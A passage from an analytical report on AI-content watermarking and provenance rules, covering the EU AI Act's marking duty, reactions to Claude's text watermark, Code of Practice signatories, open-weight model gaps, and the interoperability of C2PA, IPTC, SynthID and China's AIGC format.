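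Programmers worried most about damage to code. Others objected that Claude would mark work they had written themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that a release drafted by a person could end up with an AI watermark if Claude tidied or translated it. Stan's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) pointed out that the Act exempts proofreading, and that a publisher can run a fully AI-written article with no label.

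Some users acted on their objections. A GitHub tool advertised as stripping the watermark collected more than 10,000 stars (bookmarks) within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. TechRadar's *New models will mark AI-generated content from day one* quoted a prediction that Claude was about to start "hemorrhaging customers". Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a noticeable wave of cancelled subscriptions. Neither article gives a count of lost customers.

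Anthropic replied that the watermark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters and contains no information about the user. It argued that only the words Claude chooses can carry the pattern, so a proofread text with few corrections may contain too little of it to detect. A translation does carry the pattern because Claude chooses every word.

The evidence supports Anthropic on quality, with a reservation about code. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of the method on two models that anyone can download. On prose, the watermark changed the output no more than a different random seed did. On code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Uuk, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, said quality suffers only in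 texts shorter than about 150 words.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same tests on Claude, because the company has not released matching outputs with and without the watermark. Privacy is even harder to check, because a provider could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding which key fits, and no outside test would reveal it. Nemecek and colleagues have no evidence that Anthropic does this, but they argue that users who cannot check have some reason to assume it does.

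### What other providers do outside the EU

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October, two months after the complaints about Claude. It was to reach eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on all plans over the following weeks, but only in the EU. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that companies elsewhere that build on OpenAI's models can opt in for some models.

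OpenAI wrote that the regional approach "gives us room to learn from real-world use and feedback", according to the software developer Reece (2026), who hopes the watermark goes no further. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also calls text watermarking an early technology and found in tests that editing can weaken the mark. These are fair technical reasons for caution, and they explain why OpenAI would rather not mark text. But they apply equally inside and outside the EU, so it is the law that explains where OpenAI does mark it.

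OpenAI's decision also shows that marking only European requests is feasible. If a customer can switch the watermark on for its own requests, software can apply it to some requests and not others. The difficulty is identifying which requests are European, and OpenAI evidently judged the errors acceptable. The split may have taken time to carry out, since TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's column on AI, could not confirm on 6 November that the watermark had reached individual users.

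OpenAI's help page describes its marks for images and audio by type of content and mentions no regional limit. The company began adding C2PA metadata to images in 2024, before any of these duties applied.

Google also started early, using SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024, so the 2026 duty cannot be the main reason it watermarks text. In August 2026 it began letting users remove the visible mark from AI content, though the invisible SynthID watermark remains (Bonk, 2026). Meta uses C2PA metadata on synthetic media (InfoQ, 2026). TIMEWELL lists ChatGPT and xAI's Grok as slower than their rivals to mark text.

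Invisible marks on pictures are common well outside the EU, but much of that practice predates the law. Text is a better test of whether the EU rule spreads, because few companies marked it before they had to. For text, the two clearest responses to the rule suggest opposite answers.

### ByteDance drops its visible labels abroad

China offers a comparison, since its rules are stricter than the EU's and apply to some of the same kinds of company. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, makes the video generator Seedance 2.0. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the overseas version produces video without a visible label by default, because Chinese law does not apply to it. People in China can still use that version through a VPN.

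In China, ByteDance was already charging for output without visible labels. Its Dreamina service puts them on free users' pictures and videos but leaves them off for subscribers. Chinese law allows such copies on request, but the hidden metadata must stay in the file. Abroad, ByteDance gives all users the version without visible labels that Dreamina's subscribers pay for.

A visible label is easy to switch off by region, and customers will pay to avoid it. Under Bradford's conditions, it should therefore not spread beyond the jurisdiction that requires it, and it did not. The case is weaker evidence about hidden marks, which few customers see. It does suggest that if the EU had required providers to put a visible label on every picture, the practice would not have spread well outside the EU.

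### How California's date came to match the EU's

If other jurisdictions copied the EU's marking rules, marking would depend less on companies' choices. California's law is the closest match to the EU's, but its history fits coordination better than copying. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its transparency duties set to apply two years later. California's September 2024 law originally had an earlier start date, which an October 2025 amendment moved to the EU's date.

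Josh Becker, the California state senator who wrote the original bill, has said that the state's lawmakers worked closely with the EU so that both laws could take effect together (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*). He has also called marking "a global standard really because of my bill", crediting California rather than the EU. Washington state has since adopted a similar law.

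The shared date let providers prepare one system for images in both places, though the two laws still differ on text, platforms and cameras.

Elsewhere the EU's influence is hard to separate from China's. China has required labels on some deepfake audio and video since January 2020, and it required both visible labels and hidden marks from January 2023, more than a year before the AI Act passed. India, South Korea and Vietnam adopted their rules after the Chinese and EU rules, and could have borrowed from either.

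### Opposition in Washington

The US federal government has tried to discourage both kinds of spread. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about foreign laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act. He warned that a company might break American consumer law if it censored Americans or weakened their privacy to comply with such rules. He specifically noted that companies might be tempted to simplify compliance by applying one policy everywhere, which is how the Brussels effect works. The letter concerned speech and encryption, and hidden marks don't censor anyone, but a company's lawyers could still read it as a reason to limit features made for EU rules to the EU.

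President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state standards. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. California's marking law took effect on schedule, and the state extended it in September 2026.

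A federal standard that overrode California's would affect images more than text. Providers that now have to mark images in both the EU and California would have to do so only in the EU, and a separate EU version of the service would again be worth considering.

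## Who stays outside the mandate

Even where a marking law is in force, some AI content will go out without a mark. Holdouts are providers, platforms or users that do not adopt the standard although others do, and the law fails to bring them in for several reasons. Some large providers would rather prove compliance in their own way than join the industry code. Some providers are too small to attract a regulator's attention, or too far away for one to reach. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the marking. EU law exempts private individuals from labelling. People who want to deceive will avoid marks whatever the law requires, and the other holdouts make this easier because a forger needs only one tool that leaves no mark.

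### Large providers that did not sign the Code

The European Commission's published list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice on marking had 266 organisations on 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both.

The 103 include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs, as well as Lufthansa, the Barcelona Provincial Council and several firms that sell marking or detection tools. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AI content the Code covers, because a handful of the 103 probably generate far more than all the others together.

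Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Midjourney, Stability AI, xAI, the video generator company Runway and the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs have not signed as providers. Koopman (2026), in *ChatGPT might follow Claude's watermark pledge*, described xAI as the only major maker of language models to refuse, but Amazon also makes them and has not signed either.

A company can legally decline to sign the Code of Practice, but it then has to prove its compliance in other ways. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, it may have to compare its own measures with the Code's and can expect more requests for information. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines call the Code "the only Union-wide recognised practical framework" for demonstrating compliance. A large company can manage without the Code, and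 not signing frees it from specific promises, such as two layers of marking and detectors that work with other companies' marks by February 2027.

The list is a poor guide to which companies mark their AI-generated content. Adobe, for example, co-founded C2PA, and its Firefly image generator was adding C2PA metadata to its images well before the law applied.

Meta's signature was less predictable, because in 2025 it had publicly refused to sign a different EU code, for general-purpose AI models, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list Meta as a signatory, and lists xAI only for the chapter on safety and security. MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reported that Meta joined the marking code a year later. The 2025 code covered copyright and model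 documentation, which are closely tied to how a company trains its models. Marking comes at the end of production, and Meta was already doing it, so signing the marking code probably required less of the company. Amazon signed the 2025 code but not the 2026 one.

xAI has stayed out of most of both codes. It still has to follow the AI Act, and Elon Musk's social network X has begun testing automatic labels on posts that may be AI-generated, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*. So xAI may be refusing the Code's particular commitments more than marking as such.

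Signing also doesn't guarantee that the marks work well. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50 doesn't require an independent audit of the mark or a common test of how well it works. They warn that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual" that companies perform because the law demands it.

### The watermark OpenAI kept back

A provider can also hold out by finishing a watermark and not releasing it. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. Staff had argued for about two years over whether to use it.

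OpenAI confirmed the work and explained its hesitation. The watermark stood up well to paraphrasing, but a user could defeat it by using a translation tool, having another model reword the text, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that the watermark might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

The newspaper also described an April 2023 survey in which people around the world favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. But nearly 30% of respondents to OpenAI's survey of its own users that month objected to a watermark. Together, the surveys suggested that a watermark would benefit the public but lose OpenAI customers. OpenAI did not watermark ChatGPT's text until after the EU's duty had begun.

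### Fifty image generators before the law applied

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) measured what companies did while marking was still voluntary. *Policy & Internet* published the study in 2026 as *Missing the Mark*.

They chose 50 widely used image generators from Google's search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They made at least two pictures with each one. The first prompt was "A PhD student". The second asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the tool refused, of a flood in Maastricht. They then inspected the files' metadata, ran the watermark detectors they could get, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

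| Where the generator's model comes from | Generators tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another company's model, reached online | 15 | 6 |
| A model running on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| An undisclosed model under the provider's own brand | 15 | 3 |
| All | 50 | 19 (38%) |

The 38% figure slightly overstates how well the industry marks its images. Five of the 19 marked only some of their images, and six relied on ordinary metadata, which anyone can strip, with no signature or watermark.

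Visible labels were rarer. Nine generators (18%) put one on their pictures, and five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying for a subscription. The 8% given in the paper's abstract appears to cover only the four generators that didn't let users remove the label. None of the nine limited the label to deepfakes, the only pictures that EU law requires deployers to label.

Large companies mostly marked their AI-generated content, while small ones mostly didn't. When a small developer built an app on a large company's model, the app's output often lacked the large company's mark. Some of these developers may have assumed that the model's maker had handled marking, and others may never have thought about it, so a missing mark did not necessarily mean they were trying to hide anything.

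The study could have missed watermarks that had no public detector. It also gave a little-known app the same weight as ChatGPT. If it had weighted apps by the number of images they made, the marked share would almost certainly have been far above 38%.

The figure is a baseline, because Article 50 and California's law have since come into force and OpenAI now uses a watermark as well as metadata. Black Forest Labs, whose models lay behind many of the apps in the sample, has signed the Code. But only two of the ten companies that used their own models, OpenAI and Google, are on the Commission's list. Adobe, Midjourney, Runway, Stability AI and xAI are not, although all five were marking pictures when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them.

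### Small and distant providers

On paper, being small no longer exempts anyone. The EU never set a size threshold for marking, and California has dropped its threshold, so the state's law could apply to a student who puts a home-made image generator on a website.

A mandate is harder to enforce against providers outside the EU. Leaving aside the Hugging Face models, at most four of the 40 generators in the 2025 study came from companies listed in an EU country. Others came from China, Turkey, Vietnam, Pakistan and Bahrain. The AI Act binds foreign providers too, although the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude those whose output reaches the EU only through incidental or unforeseeable use. But a regulator in Dublin has little power over an app developer with no office, staff or bank account in Europe.

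The threat of a fine is also weaker for small companies. The AI Act caps their fines at the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, so a developer with an annual turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. It may accept that risk if leaving out the mark brings in enough extra customers.

App stores would be easier to regulate than developers abroad. Sixteen of the 50 generators were mobile apps, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found no mark from 11 of them. Apple and Google run the two main app stores outside China, and both have offices in Europe. China already requires app stores to check an app's labelling materials. If Apple and Google checked for marks before accepting an app, that would probably do more than sending dozens of letters to developers abroad.

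Some small providers need help more than pressure. The Code lets them rely on marking tools from other companies. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge for heavy use of an expensive detector.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs an image model on its own servers controls every step between the request and the finished picture. Once it publishes the model's parameters, called weights, anyone with a good enough computer can run the model and control those steps instead. How long a provenance mark lasts then depends on where the developer put it.

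The simplest place to add a watermark or metadata is after generation, when a short program can mark the finished picture. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs have published code that does this, but anyone running the model can delete the line that calls the program. A developer may also drop the step by accident when building a new interface around the model. Rijsbosch and colleagues found the same open-source watermark in six generators that did not disclose it, but no watermark in many others built on the same companies' models.

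A watermark can also be added during generation. The common type of image model starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, and the watermark can be a pattern hidden in that noise. For text, the watermark is built into how each next word is chosen. Neither method changes the model's weights, so the person running the model can avoid the watermark by using ordinary noise or ordinary word choice.

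The most durable option is to build the watermark into the model's weights. Many image models first produce a compressed version of the picture, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere have shown how to retrain the decoder so that every image it produces carries a watermark, which leaves no separate watermarking program to delete. A skilled user can still remove the watermark by replacing or retraining the decoder, but apps that use the model unchanged would watermark their images by default. That would matter a great deal for small apps, most of which did nothing to mark their images in the 2025 study.

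Signed metadata works poorly in this setting because a program that signs files on users' computers must contain the secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false records in the developer's name, so the Code relaxes its rules on protecting keys when a system runs locally.

EU law distinguishes between models and systems. A system is something people can use, such as an app or a website, and Article 50 covers it even if its code is free and open. The guidelines leave out open models, data and tools that do not amount to a system on their own, and only encourage their makers to help with marking. Suppose a man downloads a model's weights from one site and a free interface program from another, and uses them at home to make a fake picture of a flood. The model's developer arguably has no duty, because it published a model. The interface's author may also have none, because the program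 generates nothing without a model. The man does not have to label the picture if he is acting privately.

The Code does little to close this gap. It encourages model makers to build in watermarks but does not require them to. Open-source releases need only a note in the documentation asking users not to remove metadata. Black Forest Labs' signature is useful mainly because model makers may apply the Code's commitments to their models, which would make marking easier for the apps built on them.

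### What California's rule for hosting sites can reach

From January 2027, under *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, sites that distribute models must not "knowingly make available" a generative system that doesn't place the required marks.

In practice, a site such as Hugging Face would probably ask developers to declare how their systems mark output, and remove any system it learns does not do so. The word "knowingly" may be less of a loophole than it looks, because Rijsbosch and colleagues have published their testing tool. A researcher could check a popular model in minutes and send the result to the site, which could then hardly claim ignorance.

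The rule's effect depends on what it means for a downloadable system to "place" a mark. If including marking code in the package is enough, nearly every developer could comply, but almost any user could delete the code. If the mark had to survive users' changes, very few open models would qualify, so the rule would effectively ban most of them. A court is more likely to accept the first reading, since the statute concerns what the site offers and does not mention what people do with it later.

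Even a strict reading of the rule would leave a lot out. Regulators can't recall models that people have already downloaded, including versions of Stable Diffusion that have circulated since 2022. File-sharing networks have no operator for the state to sue, and foreign sites may ignore the rule. But the rule can change the default for new models, and so for the many small apps that keep it.

### Private users and people who mean to deceive

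The European Commission's guidelines give examples of private use that needs no label: deepfakes of one's own family, a student's AI-written homework, and deepfakes shared on social media in a personal capacity. According to Conventus Law, the May 2026 draft excluded from this exemption a deepfake of a local mayor shared to criticise policy. The final text no longer has that example, which seems to exempt private political deepfakes from labelling. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the exemption more narrowly.

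The exemption doesn't cover the tool's provider. In the guidelines' example of a family Christmas card with a deepfake on it, the provider still has to mark the picture.

Someone who wants to deceive people will also evade the marks, most easily by using a tool that never adds them and next most easily by removing them. Signatories of the Code promise not to offer tools whose purpose is to defeat marks, but the Code binds nobody else. China forbids everyone to supply such tools. Neither rule makes these tools hard to find, as the popularity of the program advertised as stripping Claude's watermark showed.

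### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to build cases. The EU's marking duty began to apply to most of the popular generators only on 2 December 2026, and California's rule for hosting sites has not taken effect. The number of fines is therefore not yet good evidence of how seriously authorities intend to pursue companies that don't mark their content.

An inspector can read the metadata in any file but needs the provider's detector to check a secret watermark. Signatories of the Code have to offer a detector, so they are the easiest companies to inspect, but they are also the most likely to comply. If a company has not signed, the authority has to request documents and judge an unfamiliar method. If an app developer is anonymous, the authority may first have to identify the developer. Early enforcement will therefore probably concentrate on large, identifiable companies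 that already mark most of their pictures.

### How much the holdouts matter

Holdouts may produce too little content to matter. A few large companies dominate everyday use, and they mostly mark their output. Many misleading pictures also come from people who don't mean to deceive. For example, a woman posts a picture of an imaginary flood as a joke, and strangers share it as news. She made it with the most convenient tool, which marked it. Some deliberate fakers are probably also careless enough to use a tool that marks their pictures.

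The opposing argument is that the most harmful content comes from the holdouts. Suppose people make 1,000 AI pictures, 950 of them with tools that add marks, and ten of the 1,000 are meant to deceive. If deceivers chose their tools as everyone else does, nine or ten of those ten pictures would carry a mark. If eight of the ten deceivers sought out tools that don't add marks, only two would. The overall share of marked pictures would be 95% either way, so a regulator who looked only at that share would see a success in both cases.

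The evidence people cite for the second argument is mixed. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit fakes remained on the service of xAI, the best-known company to refuse the Code. But Grok's pictures carried metadata when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested them, so the failure was in moderation. A label would not have helped the women much either, since such pictures humiliate their subjects even when every viewer knows they are fake. Fraud and forged news, however, work only if someone believes them, so there the holdouts probably do matter more than their numbers suggest, especially if viewers take an unlabeled picture for a real one.

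Which argument is closer to the truth depends on the tools deceivers use. Fact-checkers could find out by tracing the earliest copies of fakes they have already exposed and running them through the large providers' detectors. A missing mark would be ambiguous, because a platform might have removed it. But if a large share still carried a mark, that would mean forgers are less careful than the second argument assumes.

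## Marks and detectors that do not read each other

Even when providers mark their output, the mark is useful only to software built to read it. In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested how social networks treated content from the main AI tools. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to a summary by IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry. Meta AI had marked the images in a field that IPTC maintains for this purpose, but the other three networks apparently never checked it.

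### The formats in use

The Digital Source Type field is stored in a picture file alongside the caption and the photographer's name. Its value comes from a list published by IPTC, which includes an entry for media made by a trained algorithm. IPTC fields are unsigned (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*), so anyone with a metadata editor can add, change or delete the value. Platforms can read the field easily because there is no certificate to check.

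C2PA manifests use the same IPTC list inside the signed record, so OpenAI and Google describe the origin of their pictures in the same words as Meta AI, but in a different place in the file. In the March test, Instagram seemed to read only the plain field, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both, but it detected OpenAI's manifests and missed Google's because Google writes a more complex version of C2PA.

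IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the plain field and the manifest. This would take them very little effort and would probably have fixed the failures on Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest.

SynthID, Google's watermark, has spread to other companies. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia, the South Korean internet company Kakao and "soon, Apple" as partners. Apple (2026) announced in June that photographs edited with its AI tools would carry the watermark. Google detects it in the Gemini app, Search and the Chrome browser. In October, Google also opened a separate SynthID detector to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*).

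Other companies have their own watermarks. Meta said in 2024 that it put an invisible watermark in Meta AI's photorealistic pictures, and Amazon built one into its Titan image generator, with a matching detector. Adobe released TrustMark, an open-source watermark that can link a picture to its stored manifest. For text, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each run a separate system. Google and Anthropic use versions of the same method, but neither can detect the other's watermark without the other's secret key.

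| Mark | Form | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Signed metadata | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Adobe, some camera makers | LinkedIn, Pinterest in part, companies' checking tools |
| IPTC Digital Source Type | Unsigned metadata | Meta AI, and C2PA users inside their manifests | Instagram, Pinterest, Google |
| SynthID for pictures, video and audio | Watermark | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao | Google's products and detector, and OpenAI's tool for OpenAI content |
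| Other watermarks | Watermark with its own method or key | Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and others | Mostly the company that wrote it |
| AIGC field | Metadata, signature optional | Providers that serve the Chinese public | Chinese platforms, by law |

### The cost of many detectors

The metadata formats are public, so one program could read all of them, but watermarks are harder to check. Suppose a fact-checker receives the picture of the flooded high street from an unknown sender, with its metadata gone. She doesn't know which company's tool made it, if any did, so she has to try each company's detector. IPTC describes fact-checkers uploading pictures by hand to one provider's system after another. Checking 20 pictures with 13 detectors would take 260 uploads, or more than four hours at a minute each.

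This work can't always be automated. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the portal's terms set daily limits and ban bulk checks by software. Google also keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours, which may worry a journalist with an unpublished picture. Using 13 detectors means giving the picture to as many as 13 companies.

Adding detectors also raises the chance of a wrong accusation. A false flag is a detector's report of a watermark in content that has none. If each of N independent detectors wrongly flags 1% of human work, a genuine photograph passes all of them with probability 0.99^N, so

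**chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.99^N**

If each detector is 99% reliable on genuine photographs and their errors are independent, about 122 of every 1,000 genuine photographs would be wrongly flagged by at least one of 13 detectors. With 103 detectors, one for each organisation that had signed the provider section of the EU's Code by November, the number would be about 645.

The real figures are probably lower. Many signatories share a watermark or buy one from a supplier, so the number of separate detectors is far below 103. The best detectors also have false-flag rates below 1%. According to Rijo, Google DeepMind's researchers reported that a partner version of SynthID found 99.72% of marked pictures after the worst alterations they tried, at a false-flag rate of 0.1%. At that rate, 13 detectors would wrongly flag about 1.3% of genuine pictures and 103 would flag about 10%.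 To keep the combined rate at 1%, each of 103 detectors could wrongly flag only about one genuine picture in 10,000. Makers can reach that rate by requiring a stronger signal before a detector reports a watermark, but the detector then misses more marked pictures.

Signed metadata doesn't add to this total, since a valid signature from a trusted company does not turn up in a file by chance.

### Thirteen companies in August 2026

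Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, took a census of public detectors in August 2026, after the EU and Californian duties began. They chose thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law, which still had its million-user threshold:

- the general AI providers Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, and xAI's Grok
- Adobe and Midjourney, which make image generators
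- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make talking avatars
- ElevenLabs for voices and Suno for music
- TikTok, which has its own generating features.

Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The census also included 243 tests. Only one of the companies with a detector had a tool that recognised every image from its own generator.

The second finding is more worrying because these pictures came from the company's own product and were the easiest a detector will get. Whether the generator left out the mark or the detector missed it, the user learns nothing. The detectors here made the opposite error from the one the false-flag calculation covers, so a fact-checker who tried every available tool and found nothing would have learned little about the picture.

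The August census came before the EU's December deadline for systems already on the market, so a missing detector was not necessarily a breach in the EU, although Indicator saw an apparent conflict with current legal duties. Google has since opened its portal to everyone, but the portal recognises only the marks of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and its front page carries the warning that it "is not a general AI detector". ElevenLabs was not among the four, although InfoQ (2026) reported in May that it had adopted SynthID.

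The European Commission's Code also lets signatories restrict watermark detection for ordinary text to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, until the technology is more reliable. A teacher who wants to check an essay may therefore have no detector to use.

### Variety, lock-in and converters

Paul David and Shane Greenstein, in *The Economics of Compatibility Standards* (1990), sorted standards by how they come about, and the marks fit their scheme well. One owner may promote a standard, as Google does with SynthID. Companies may agree on one in a voluntary body, as they did with C2PA and the IPTC field. A government may impose one, as China did. Some standards spread without a sponsor, as the open-source watermark that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in six generators did.

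A performance mandate allows all of these at once. Platforms and fact-checkers then have to deal with the variety, which is the argument for choosing one format by law.

The objection to choosing a standard early is that the choice may be a bad one. A regulator has the most influence over which version of a technology wins when the technology is new, which is also when it has the least information about which is best. David called governments in this position "blind giants". The choice can then outlast its usefulness, because a company that abandoned the common format on its own would lose compatibility with everyone else. Markets can lock in a poor format too, but replacing it doesn't require a legislative vote. The objection is weaker for pictures now that C2PA is the usual form of signed metadata, but it is still persuasive for watermarks, because most of the public evidence that SynthID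 is the best one comes from Google.

A converter can connect several formats without replacing them. In the 1890s American power companies used rotary converters to supply direct-current customers from new alternating-current stations, which let the two systems run together while the older one declined. The equivalent for marks would be software that translates one format into another, or a service that passes a picture to every company's detector.

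Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found in *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992) that a converter between formats can leave an industry worse off. In an invented example, 80 companies use format A and 20 use format B. Each company gains 1 for every company on its own format, counting itself, and the 20 companies save a further 30 each by using B because it suits their products. Without a converter, a company on B gets 20 + 30 = 50 and could get 81 by switching, so all 20 switch and every company ends up with 100. With a free converter that delivers 70% of the benefit of the companies on the other format, a company on B gets 20 + 56 + 30 = 106 and stays on B. The 80 companies on A get only 80 + 14 = 94. The total falls from 10,000 to 9,640, even though the 20 companies on B are better off.

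A service that queried every watermark detector could have this effect, since a company would have less reason to adopt a watermark that other companies' detectors already read. But the example leaves out the risk that a single attack on a shared watermark would work on everyone's pictures. So one format looks right for metadata, where the format is public anyway, and linked detectors look like a reasonable second best for watermarks.

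Farrell and Saloner also found that a firm that is the only supplier of a technology may gain by making conversion costly. Google is in that position with SynthID. According to InfoQ, Google had offered outside organisations only early access in May to an interface that lets software check for SynthID. Security is a good enough reason for these limits. Still, if SynthID becomes the usual watermark, platforms will depend on a competitor's terms to read it.

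### What is pushing companies together

The largest step so far came from the market. OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it would put SynthID in its pictures, although it had earlier built its own audio watermark. In the same announcement, it discussed its certification under C2PA's conformance programme. Two of the largest makers of AI pictures now use the same watermark, and Apple's decision adds a third large company.

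OpenAI and Google share a watermark, but this did not immediately give users one place to check content. At launch, OpenAI limited its public tool to content from its own products and said it aimed to support checking across companies in the following months. Google's portal covers both companies' marks.

Legal pressure comes from the EU's Code. For metadata, signatories had to follow established standards from the start. The Code names no format, but IPTC reads its requirements as a description that only C2PA meets. For watermarks the European Commission's text acknowledges that no standards exist yet, and it gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors by at least one of these routes:

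- a standard interface that passes a query to the relevant detectors and returns results any tool can interpret
- a signpost, which is a small mark anyone can read that shows which company's detector to use
- a detector run jointly by a group of signatories and open to others
- another solution that works comparably well.

An interface that sends each picture to all 103 detectors saves the user from uploading it to each one, but the chance of a false flag stays at 64% in the example. A signpost that sends the picture to one detector brings the chance back to about 1%. However, a mark that anyone can read is easier to find and strip, and once it is gone the user has to try every detector again. A joint detector seems the most accurate of the named routes because it could set its threshold for the combined result, but it requires rivals to trust each other with the technical details of their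 watermarks.

Since signatories may choose, one could add a signpost while another offers an interface, and a checking tool would have to support both. Cooley's *Second Draft of Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Published* (2026) describes an earlier draft that made cooperation on a common detection interface mandatory. The final text does commit signatories to adopt new standards as they emerge. It also requires a company that replaces its detector to make sure the new one still reads the old marks, since otherwise every change of technology would leave millions of pictures with marks the new detector couldn't read.

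Formal standards are arriving slowly. The German standards body DIN's catalogue entry *Authenticity of information* shows that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began work on C2PA's format in October 2024 as project 22144 and had a draft by January 2025. The Association for Information Science and Technology (ASIS&T) voted No on a later draft, but ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* shows that it accepted the technical details and asked for a check on the versions of the other standards cited. ISO has a companion project for PDF files. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), a related framework for trust in media, came out in January 2025 and was soon marked for revision.

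Becoming an ISO standard would matter most for C2PA in California, where platforms only have to read formats that are widely adopted and come from an established standards body. ISO status would meet the second condition, but C2PA might still not count as widely adopted.

European standards bodies have contributed less. The Commission's 2023 request to CEN and CENELEC, the main standards bodies for the AI Act, dealt with high-risk systems. In June 2026 the Code's drafters wrote that European and international marking standards still had to emerge, particularly for watermarks. A European watermark standard by February 2027 therefore looks unlikely, and what the deadline achieves will probably depend on the companies' own arrangements.

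Apple is adopting SynthID for edited pictures but has built its own system for genuine ones. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the image data at the sensor and develops the photograph on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. Anyone who relies on such a photograph is trusting Apple instead of C2PA's trust list. If the mode becomes popular, platforms will need another reader, this one for marks meant to show that a picture is real.

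### The Chinese format

China's format differs from the others in law and in design. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, shows that the AIGC field contains the AI declaration, names and numbers from the provider and the platform, and two reserved entries for companies' own security measures. A committee guide from August 2025 specifies where the field goes in each image format and includes sample code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

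Engineers elsewhere could therefore easily write software to read the field, but trusting it is harder. The reserved entries may contain a signature, but the standard leaves the method to each company and sets up no shared list of trusted signers. A European platform that labelled pictures based on this field could be fooled by anyone who added it to a genuine photograph. Instagram takes the same risk with the IPTC field, so the objection isn't decisive.

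The two systems can also conflict. When a Chinese platform adds its name and number to the field, it changes the file, and C2PA's hash covers almost everything in an ordinary picture file except the manifest. A picture that arrived with a valid manifest would then fail C2PA's check unless the platform also signed a new manifest recording the change.

A converter would work better in one direction than the other. Software in China could check OpenAI's signature and then write "AI-generated" and "OpenAI" into the AIGC field, losing the signature but keeping the facts. In the other direction, a converter could sign a manifest stating only that the file had a field naming a Chinese provider, because it could not confirm that the provider wrote the field.

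For companies, the split is mostly an added expense of selling in two markets. ByteDance has to write and read the AIGC field in China, while C2PA (2026) announced in July that ByteDance's subsidiary TikTok had joined its steering committee. The harm comes when content crosses the border. A Chinese AI video reposted on LinkedIn may have a valid mark that LinkedIn doesn't read. In the other direction, Chinese rules at least let a platform label content as "suspected" AI if it finds other traces of AI generation, and a C2PA manifest could count as one.

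C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, both take part in a collaboration on media authenticity led by the World Standards Cooperation, an alliance of the three main international standards bodies. A single format seems unattainable, since China has put its own into a mandatory standard and neither side is likely to let the other decide whose signatures are accepted. A table matching the AIGC entries to C2PA's would be much easier to negotiate, and it would let platforms on either side label the other's content without any provider having to change the metadata it writes.

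## How much AI content is labelled in practice

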